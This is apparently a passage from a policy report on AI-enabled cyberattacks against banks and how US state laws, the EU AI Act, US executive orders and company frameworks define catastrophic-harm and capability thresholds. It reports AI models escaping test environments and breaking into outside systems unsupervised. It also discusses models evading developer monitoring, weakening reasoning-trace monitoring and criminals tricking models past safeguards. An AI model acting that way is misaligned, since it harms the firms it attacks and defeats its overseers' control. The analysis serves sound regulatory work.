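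The IMF staff note that followed in June argues that the main danger is scale, because AI lets attackers find and use the same weakness at many institutions in a short time. It also argues that AI is unlikely to bring entirely new kinds of attack. It adds that poorer countries rely on the same global software as rich ones but often patch it more slowly. The July bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) concludes that the costs of attack and defence "may favour attackers".

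The ESRB went furthest, raising its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It also adopted a formal warning, which EU law reserves for significant risks to financial stability. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) states that no fully effective defence exists against AI-enabled attacks if they strike many institutions at once. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published the warning, the Bank of England also reported on the risks that frontier models pose to financial institutions' cyber defences, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*.

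At the end of August the Financial Stability Board said that, of the dangers posed by frontier AI, its effect on cyber risk was the "most immediate concern". *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) also warns of fragile government bond markets, trouble in private lending and overpriced assets. These risks are connected, because the research on the pandemic suggests that an attack would do more damage in a market already under strain.

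The many similar warnings issued within five months are not independent confirmation, because the ESRB, the BIS bulletin and the IMF note all rely on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The cyber range they cite had no defenders. The ESRB also acknowledges that data on real-world use of the models were limited, and none of the three documents estimates the probability of a systemic attack. Their case that trouble can spread between banks is stronger, because it rests on payment records and real outages and would hold without AI. The evidence on the models has also grown since August, as newer models have solved a harder range and attackers have used AI against banks in several countries.

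### The case that banks can cope

Sceptics can first point out that the largest banks spend heavily on security and are supervised more closely than other firms, which makes them much harder to break into than a typical company. There has been no public demonstration of an AI model taking over a network as large and as closely watched as theirs.

Most attackers do not need a sophisticated exploit. Adrian and colleagues note that the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected in 2025 used no malicious software. The intruders moved through authorised routes and trusted systems, for example by using a stolen password. Britain's NCSC likewise found that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses. If most attacks work this way, stronger log-in checks and prompt patching would prevent more harm than restricting AI models.

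This is a good argument about priorities but a weaker one about the future. Attackers may have relied on stolen passwords partly because exploits were expensive, and AI is making them cheap. Suppose 20 of every 100 breaches begin with a software flaw, and AI triples this number and leaves the rest unchanged. Total breaches would rise by 40 per cent, even though most would still begin in other ways. AI can also help an intruder who enters with a stolen password move through the network faster.

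The sceptics' best evidence is that the damage from a break-in can be contained. In the attack on the American supplier, manual payments and longer opening hours kept the damage small. Banks also hold far larger reserves than they did before the 2008 financial crisis, so the value of daily payments relative to reserves has fallen about a hundredfold. A central bank could cover even the $1 trillion shortfall in the five-day simulation, since the Federal Reserve added more than that to its balance sheet within a few weeks in spring 2020. Central banks can therefore deal with a shortage of money if banks' systems work well enough to borrow it and pass it on, but they can do much less for a bank that cannot trust its records.

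### Many attacks at once

The main reply to the sceptics is that these protections have been tested mostly against one failure at a time. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 per cent chance of an outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, the chance of three or more banks failing in the same week is about 1 in 8,800. Now suppose that half of each bank's risk comes from a flaw in software that all ten use, and that attackers who exploit it hit every bank at once. The expected number of outages stays the same, and a supervisor who looked at each bank separately would see no change, but the chance that all ten fail together is now 1 in 200.

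Back-up plans can fail for the same reason. A bank may count on another supplier, emergency investigators or a loan from another bank. These may be available if it is the only victim, but may not be if other banks are attacked at the same time. Eisenbach and colleagues compare this to a crowded trade, in which each investor expects to sell easily and forgets that the others will be selling too. Similarly, a bank planning for an attack on itself may forget that such an attack makes attacks on other banks more likely.

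Defenders could also cause simultaneous outages themselves. Banks normally test a patch before installing it to make sure it does not break anything. If AI-built exploits appear within hours, banks have to choose between staying exposed and testing less. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike outage as an example of what a fault in widely used software can do. A faulty patch that every bank rushes to install on the same day could do similar damage without an attack.

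The evidence that one cyberattack could disable many banks together is still incomplete. Attackers hit 16 South Korean financial firms in a short period, but they stole data and did not stop payments. The outage in Ghana affected dozens of banks at once and is closer to what the authorities fear, though nobody has shown how much AI contributed. A larger outage would require a flaw that exposes many well-defended banks, and either an attacker who wants disruption more than money or an accident on a similar scale. The danger is most plausible for small and medium-sized banks that depend on one supplier, because a single break-in at that supplier could take them all offline. The largest banks would be harder to disable all at once, but simulations suggest that losing even one of them for several days would put the financial system under serious strain.

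## Damage thresholds in American law and bills

American AI laws measure the harm from a cyberattack in casualties and dollars, whereas the New York Fed's simulations measure it in missing reserves and impaired banks. California, New York and Illinois all base AI developers' duties on the term "catastrophic risk", which they define in nearly identical words. Whether those duties cover a given kind of attack on a bank therefore depends largely on that definition.

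### California's definition, clause by clause

The sentence first became law in California's SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size.

Because the definition describes a risk, a developer may have to manage it before any harm occurs. "Foreseeable" excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably expect, and "material" presumably excludes remote ones, but the act gives no probability threshold for either. If a developer believes its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is material.

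A model can contribute materially without being the only cause. If an AI agent enters a bank through a flaw that the bank should have patched months earlier, the bank's negligence does not exclude the case from the definition.

The harm must be either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property losses and damage. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen deposits, cryptocurrency and destroyed data plausibly count as well as wrecked machines. The harm must also arise from a single incident, though the act does not specify how to tell one incident from two.

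Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

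The act requires both the harm and the conduct. A $5 billion loss does not qualify unless a model did something on the list, and a model's escape from its developer does not qualify unless harm on the scale the act requires could foreseeably follow. Summaries often omit such conditions. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which leaves out the conduct and the serious injuries. *Guide to SB 1047*, a LessWrong post about California's earlier bill, lists weapons of mass destruction, $500 million in damage and mass casualties as if any one were enough, though under that bill a weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties.

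### Attacks that people direct

The act's phrase about human oversight excludes a cyberattack that people supervise, however much of the work a model does. For weapons, expert-level assistance from a model is enough, even if a person is in charge throughout. The act has no matching clause for cyberattacks, so its definition covers a terrorist who uses a model to make nerve gas but not a gang that supervises the same model in a cyberattack to empty a bank.

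This is hard to reconcile with the legislature's own reasons. The act's findings mention malicious uses as well as malfunctions, and give AI-enabled hacking as an example of the danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also warned that state-sponsored attackers could use AI to attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. Those attackers would presumably supervise their own operation.

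The rest of the act's wording makes it hard to argue that a criminal's supervision is not "meaningful human oversight", even though the phrase usually means responsible control in AI policy. The act refers to human intervention in general, not to the developer's, and a criminal who corrects a model when it gets stuck is intervening in any ordinary sense of the word.

A more difficult question is how little a person can do before the oversight stops being meaningful. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, people stepped in at only a few key moments, but they made important decisions, such as choosing targets and approving the next stage of an intrusion. With the agentic frameworks of autumn 2026, a person can describe a goal and walk away. An attack of this kind might fall within the definition, because oversight, intervention and supervision all happen during an activity,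 whereas an instruction comes before it. The committee's analysis gives this reading some support, because it justifies the list of conduct partly by models' ability to operate with "minimal or no human prompting". If the reading is right, the definition covers an attack that a criminal leaves to run unattended but not an identical attack that the criminal supervises.

The definition fits unauthorised AI action much better. OpenAI's models evaded control by escaping a closed test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had not escaped when they got into outside companies' systems, but the cyberattack clause could cover those attacks because nobody was supervising them. Both incidents fall outside the definition only because they caused too little harm.

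### Exclusions and lost share value

The act excludes risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form, risk from the federal government's lawful activity, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first exclusion counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer of a model that runs inside an attack framework such as ARTEX cannot rely on the third exclusion if the model carried out much of the attack.

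Under a provision separate from the definition, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as lost or damaged property. Without it, a 1 per cent fall in the shares of a company worth $100 billion, which can happen on an ordinary day, would reach the $1 billion threshold. The provision covers only equity, so it does not exclude other financial losses from a cyberattack, such as a fall in the price of government bonds or depositors being left with less than their bank owed them.

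The same definition also helps decide which events a developer must report as a "critical safety incident". Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized counts, but theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If thieves copied a model's weights and used them to steal $900 million from banks without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the theft. A model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, is the only category that requires neither an injury nor a $1 billion loss. The committee lists narrowing these categories to events that "actually result in harm" among the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

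California's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which covers the theft of model weights if it leads to any property damage. An employee could therefore have a protected right to report a danger that the company would have no duty to report even after the damage occurred.

### How the line moved

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the term included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model could conduct the attack itself or give "precise instructions" for it, so an attack that people directed could qualify. The same thresholds applied to harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The term also covered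 other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health in California. This definition almost certainly covers a large payment system but not a chain of clothes shops. The bill also counted a "series" of cyberattacks together. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) summarises an earlier draft with even plainer wording, which counted damage from "multiple related incidents".

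In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. The South Korean bank breaches support his argument, since the attacker CrowdStrike studied relied mainly on a cheap model. SB 53 nevertheless kept the test of 10^26 operations. It changed the definition of harm, doubling the dollar figure and removing the references to a series of attacks and to precise instructions, along with the catch-all clause. It also broadened the definition in one respect, because it does not mention critical infrastructure and an attack on any kind of target can therefore qualify.

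New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, an early version of the bill from 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". A model's criminal conduct qualified if the model acted with "limited human intervention". The version that became the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the figures but changed "limited" to "no meaningful".

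The two New York texts also treated harm by human actors differently. In the early text, a developer's activities could count as the cause if they made it substantially easier or more likely for someone to inflict the harm, which is close to a legal test of uplift. The later text required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct to be a foreseeable and probable consequence, and the harm to be reasonably preventable through better design or security. A developer could defeat the claim by disproving any one of these three conditions.

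Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original article and adopts California's definition, including the provision on equity.

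New York's new law is stricter in one respect, since 51 casualties are now enough where the original required 100, but it is narrower in others. The original had no single-incident test and covered a wide range of crimes. It also applied to some models that a developer had trained on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The new law has no such clause, so it doesn't cover distilled models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Meserole described distillation to Congress as a route to dangerous smaller models.

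The original wording would probably also have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. It defined a "safety incident" to include a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the replacement wording, OpenAI would most likely not have to report the break-in unless the model had also deceived the company.

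Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk as California does and likewise leaves out lost equity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model for state laws.

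| Text | Casualties | Damage | Human role in a cyberattack | Several attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | People may direct it | Counted as a series |
| RAISE Act, original text | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No meaningful intervention | No single-incident test |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Single incident only |

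SB 1047 would have raised its dollar threshold each year with inflation, but the three current laws don't adjust theirs. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys today, so the laws will gradually cover smaller harms without being amended.

California has no scheduled review of its damage threshold. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold. In New York and Illinois, the agencies in charge can recommend changes to any part of the law, in reports due from 2028 and 2029 respectively.

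### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none would override stronger state laws, so California's definition would still matter if one passed. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability covers unauthorised AI action and leaves deliberate misuse to other provisions. The state definitions also mainly cover unauthorised AI action when they address cyberattacks.

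The shutdown bill from Lieu and Moran, which also had not become law, has a much lower damage threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million. The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank exceeded that amount but was about a tenth of California's dollar threshold.

### Four invented cases

The wording is easiest to judge when applied to particular events. In each case, we assume that the model meets the test of 10^26 operations and contributed materially to the harm, and that its developer could have foreseen the danger.

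Suppose criminals use a model to break into hundreds of companies and lock their data. They choose the victims, check the model's progress and negotiate the ransoms, and the victims lose $2 billion. The campaign would not count under SB 53, because people supervised the attacks. If the criminals tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, a lawyer could argue that it had evaded its developer's control. But that argument would make almost every misuse an evasion of control, and the law's wording on human oversight would then have no effect. The campaign could also fail the single-incident test, since it has hundreds of victims. If the criminals had only typed in a goal and left, it would be unclear whether the attacks had human oversight.

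**The same damage by an AI acting alone.** During an internal test, a model escapes and breaks into the systems of a company that supplies software to banks. It destroys records at dozens of the banks, which cost $2 billion to replace. This counts because the model carried out a cyberattack that nobody was supervising and also evaded its developer's control. All the damage came from one break-in at one supplier, so it is hard to describe as more than one incident.

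If an unsupervised AI agent stole $50 million from each of forty banks, again $2 billion in total, the conduct would qualify under SB 53, but no single theft would come near the damage threshold. At least 21 would have to count together to pass it. A court might well see a single incident if the agent used one flaw at a shared supplier to rob all forty banks in an afternoon. It probably would not if the agent worked through the banks over four months, using different flaws. California's legislators twice used language covering linked attacks in SB 1047 but did not use it in SB 53, which counts against combining the thefts.

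In a hypothetical outage, an unsupervised agent shuts down a payment system for three days. Shops and other businesses lose $1.5 billion in sales, and the shares of the affected banks fall by $4 billion, but nobody loses money from an account. The $4 billion does not count, because the act excludes lost equity. It is unclear whether the lost sales count. A shop does not own a sale it hoped to make, which suggests that losing the sale is not a loss of property. But the legislature excluded lost equity by name and did not mention lost income, so a lawyer could argue that other financial losses count. New York's original phrase, damages to "rights in money or property", might have been slightly broader, but it would not have settled the question either.

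| Case | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, original text | SB 53 and the laws that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware that people direct, $2 billion | Counts if the victims are critical infrastructure | Probably does not count | Does not count |
| Same damage, AI acting alone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Forty linked thefts of $50 million | Counts as a series, if the banks are critical infrastructure | Probably counts | Unclear, and less likely if spread over months |
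| Payment outage, lost sales and share value | Probably counts | Unclear | Share value does not count; lost sales unclear |

The vetoed bill would have covered more of these cases than any law that followed. An AI causing $2 billion of damage by itself is the only case that clearly counts under the bill and all of those laws, but it is also the least like anything on record. The recorded attacks on banks mostly resemble the ransomware campaign or the linked thefts, but are much smaller.

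### The case for a number

With a numerical threshold, companies and officials know in advance which dangers the law covers. *Guide to SB 1047* imagines a governor who is furious about an AI model's social media posts and demands that the attorney general shut it down. The attorney general replies that the bill covers only catastrophic harm, and that it would be hard to persuade a court that rude posts had done $500 million of damage. This is a good argument for a specific definition, but SB 1047 was a weak example because it also covered comparable harms, which left officials some discretion. The argument suits SB 53 better because it has no such catch-all.

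Supporters add that the laws burden very few firms. In 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that SB 1047 would affect only models costing more than $100 million in computing power to train, and would forbid their use only in extreme cases. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But the number of firms covered depends on these computing power and revenue tests. The damage threshold determines only which dangers those firms must assess, so lowering it to $100 million would give them more to assess without bringing in any new companies.

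A high damage threshold also keeps the law focused on harms that AI makes newly possible. The working group that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended concentrating on marginal risk, the risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee applied this idea to each item on SB 53's list, arguing for instance that a large cyberattack used to require a skilled computer scientist. That reasoning supports the choice of which conduct to cover more than the choice of damage figures. It also applies equally to a person who uses a model to attack a bank, whom the definition leaves out.

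### The case against it

Critics can fairly call the figures arbitrary. Between 2024 and 2026, the damage thresholds in these texts moved from $500 million to $1 billion and from 100 casualties to just over 50, and no change in the danger explains either move. The usual reply is that every legal limit is somewhat arbitrary, and that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though 29 is nearly as dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of having some number, but a developer cannot measure how much damage its model might do the way a driver can check a speedometer. These laws therefore leave each large developer to define its own capability thresholds for deciding when a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

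The $1 billion threshold may also be too high. No recorded AI-related case has a documented loss near it, and only rare older incidents, such as NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage, exceeded it. The threshold still makes sense for planning, because the laws concern foreseeable risk and a developer must plan for a $1 billion attack even if none has occurred. It is harder to defend for incident reports, because most reportable events require actual harm. An official could receive no reports from a developer whose models had caused ten separate losses of $300 million each.

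Leaving out attacks that people direct is harder to defend, since they make up nearly all the misuse on record. The same definition covers a model that helps people make chemical weapons, even though the criminal law already punishes those people. That weakens the argument that the criminal law is enough for attacks people direct, and that a developer should answer only for what its model does unprompted. A better defence is that the definition will cover more attacks as models need less supervision. GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help on AISI's hardest range, and an attack by a criminal who left such a model to work alone could well fall within the definition. Whether an attack was covered would then depend on how closely the criminal supervised the model, which a developer cannot control or easily find out.

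Damage thresholds can also miss repeated smaller harms. If AI lets criminals carry out a thousand thefts of $5 million each, the total is $5 billion, but every theft is far below the threshold. This is the most likely pattern if the NCSC is right about the autumn's tools. Lowering the threshold would not be enough by itself, because each of the forty thefts in the hypothetical case is below even the $100 million in the shutdown bill.

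Legal Examiner, a legal news site, complains more broadly that Illinois's duty to report incidents does not cover harms that many Americans have already suffered from AI, such as automated refusals of insurance claims and unfair layoffs. A law about catastrophes can reasonably leave these to the courts, where people are already suing over them. Relying on existing institutions works less well for linked cyberattacks. The police and the bank's supervisor would deal with each theft, but they may not know that the same model was behind all of them, whereas its developer might.

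Two phrases from earlier texts would fix much of this. Counting a "series" of attacks, as SB 1047 did, would include the linked thefts. Covering a model that gives expert-level assistance in a cyberattack, as the laws already do for weapons, would include the ransomware campaign. Neither change would extend the laws to more firms or lower the $1 billion threshold. Developers would probably object that they cannot tell whether separate customers are part of one campaign, and that a model's help to an attacker often looks the same as its help to a defender. Both objections have some merit, but the laws concern foreseeable risk, which a developer can assess without identifying every criminal.

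Neither phrase would deal with the payment outage, where the problem is the unit of measurement. An outage delays most of the affected money rather than destroying it, so a three-day failure at a clearing house could strain many banks while destroying little property. SB 1047 came closer to addressing the financial danger because its threshold depended partly on whether the target was critical infrastructure, although it still required a dollar figure for damage. A threshold for finance could instead measure how long a vital service is down and how many people or firms depend on it. The British government similarly describes its reasonable worst case as a week without one market infrastructure firm.

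## Capability thresholds in European rules, US orders and company policies

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, which a developer or a government can test before release, whereas nobody can observe the harm that a damage threshold depends on until an attack happens. If a model takes over a well-defended practice network in a test, its developer can add safeguards before criminals try to use it against a bank.

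This approach also avoids some of the difficulties in California's definition. A model has the same abilities however closely a criminal supervises it, so testers do not have to predict the level of supervision. No one has to decide whether forty thefts count as one incident, either.

A model's ability is only the first step in the threat model. Attackers may never obtain a capable model, and a bank may recover from an attack in a day. Whoever sets a capability threshold must still decide how much ability is too much, which is partly a judgement about harm. The European Union, the US government and the AI companies each leave that judgement to different people.

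### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models only to those with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the companies and products that use the model.

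The European definition sets no minimum number of casualties or financial loss in euros. A three-day payment outage that destroyed no property could count in Europe as harm to public security or society, though it fits California's definition poorly. The disadvantage is that reasonable officials could disagree about whether a smaller outage was "significant".

The Act also has a simpler test, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing, either on its own initiative or after a panel of independent scientists alerts it. California has no such procedure for a small model that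 proves unusually good at hacking.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes cyber risk more fully. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code describes it as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk by making attacks much easier for beginners or making skilled attackers' operations much more damaging. The code's examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically and generating exploits.

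This wording covers attacks that people direct, which the state laws leave out. Loss of control is a separate entry on the same list, so the code covers both senses of "rogue".

The code leaves each signatory to decide at what level of ability a model becomes too dangerous. The signatory defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model has not reached. It must then justify the tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the Office can challenge them.

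### The 2023 order

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. One of the order's three examples was "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets". A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, because the definition concerned the underlying ability.

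The order contained two complementary definitions, as LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out. The second mattered more in practice. It applied the duty to report to models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote more precise conditions. A company could check that from its own records without measuring its model's hacking ability. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished its own rule.

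### The June 2026 order

Trump's June 2026 order bases its threshold on models' hacking ability, not on computing power. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA.

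A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published tests could end up in a model's training data, which would make its score meaningless, and they would show foreign attackers what American officials consider most useful. The NSA is well placed to judge because it both breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, but it also has its own reasons for wanting early access to a powerful hacking tool. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

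Keeping the scheme's rules secret as well is harder to justify. The White House showed the framework to selected companies in early August and did not let them photograph it. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from August). In a second *Scoop* (2026), Axios quoted someone as saying that the definition amounts to telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

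In November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Banks have no public list they can check to see whether the government has examined a model that attackers may soon use against them.

The framework is also narrower than the order, which has no exception for open-weight models. The framework reportedly excludes them and does not restrict them after release. This exception is odd because a developer cannot recall published weights, so testing before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones. A voluntary American scheme could not reach Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the administration might reply, but that does not explain why the framework should exclude American developers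 of open models.

Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers have a different worry, which is that the government's review will become a mark of approval and push customers towards the few large companies that took part in the discussions.

### How voluntary is it?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed in July.

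The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its main argument is convincing, since a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products has a strong reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article by the same author, reports that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

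The agencies had until 1 August to set the capability threshold for a covered model, but the government restricted both companies' models before that deadline. In June, at least, the order's threshold did not determine which models the public could use.

### Gold Eagle

The same order directed the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws, unrelated to the clearing houses that settle trades. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War taking part. Companies and open-source projects report flaws to Gold Eagle, which checks that they are real, ranks them and coordinates the patches. It also tries to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans of the same software.

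A shared list of flaws can spare overloaded open-source maintainers duplicate reports and put the most dangerous flaws first. Pooling the searches also spreads their cost, which a single bank has little reason to cover. However, Gold Eagle cannot make a small bank's supplier install a patch, and when the White House announced the launch, it did not say how many flaws had been fixed.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says Treasury's statements suggest that financial institutions will come first. The law firm also warned that the main legal protections for companies that share such information ran only until 30 September 2026. A bank's lawyers may advise against reporting an unpatched flaw if the report could be used in a lawsuit.

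Gold Eagle accepts flaws whether a frontier model, a cheap model or a person found them, so it does not depend on the capability threshold. This approach fits the evidence from the autumn's attacks better than a rule about the largest models would.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is the only main company policy with both a damage figure and a detailed description of cyber abilities. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times California's. NotPetya, which cost about $10 billion, would be ten times California's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

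The gap matters less than it seems, because OpenAI uses the figure to decide which kinds of danger to track. A model's rating depends on its abilities, so nobody has to show that it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A $2 billion ransomware campaign would fall far short of "severe harm", but a model able to run one could still receive a high rating.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) quotes the wording of the two levels. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It can do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations.

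A model is rated Critical if, with the right tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Models rated High need safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also need them during development, because a dangerous model can be stolen or act without permission before it is released.

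OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. During Astra's development, the company announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for the model, and it confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was OpenAI's first model rated Critical. Bot Mutiny reported the same rating for GPT-6 Cyber.

Astra went on general release two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber use. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring, and encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). A model rated "Critical" therefore needs stronger protection but can still be sold.

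One of those protections may be getting harder to apply. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the system card announcing Astra's rating also reported a substantial decline in how well this monitoring works.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

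Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets no level of cyber capability at which the company must act. Version 2.2 mentioned models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, but left the exact threshold and safeguards for later. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category without setting either, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, and a separate compliance document sorts cyber risks into tiers.

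Two months after dropping the category, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected partners because of what it could do to software. The company acted on a dangerous capability without a published threshold, and was more cautious than OpenAI later was with Astra. But outsiders have no commitment to hold Anthropic to if it decides differently next time.

Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it by giving attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The policy gives no figure for "severe". In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for this threshold but had not reached it.

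Meta starts from three outcomes it wants to prevent. The first is the fully automated takeover of a company network that follows good security practice, such as installing every patch. The second is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them. The third is widespread economic damage from automated scams. Meta then describes each attack in enough detail to test. For the second, for example, the flaws must take a team of human experts at least a month to find, and the model must find them for much less than criminals would charge.

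### The thresholds side by side

| Rule or policy | Harm named | Cyber ability named | Who tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Developer, answerable to the AI Office | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| 2023 US order, revoked | Serious risk to security, the economy or health, with no figure | Automated discovery and exploitation against many targets | Developer | Reports to the Commerce Department |
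| June 2026 US order | None beyond national security in general | Classified | US government, led on this by the NSA | Voluntary early access for up to 30 days |
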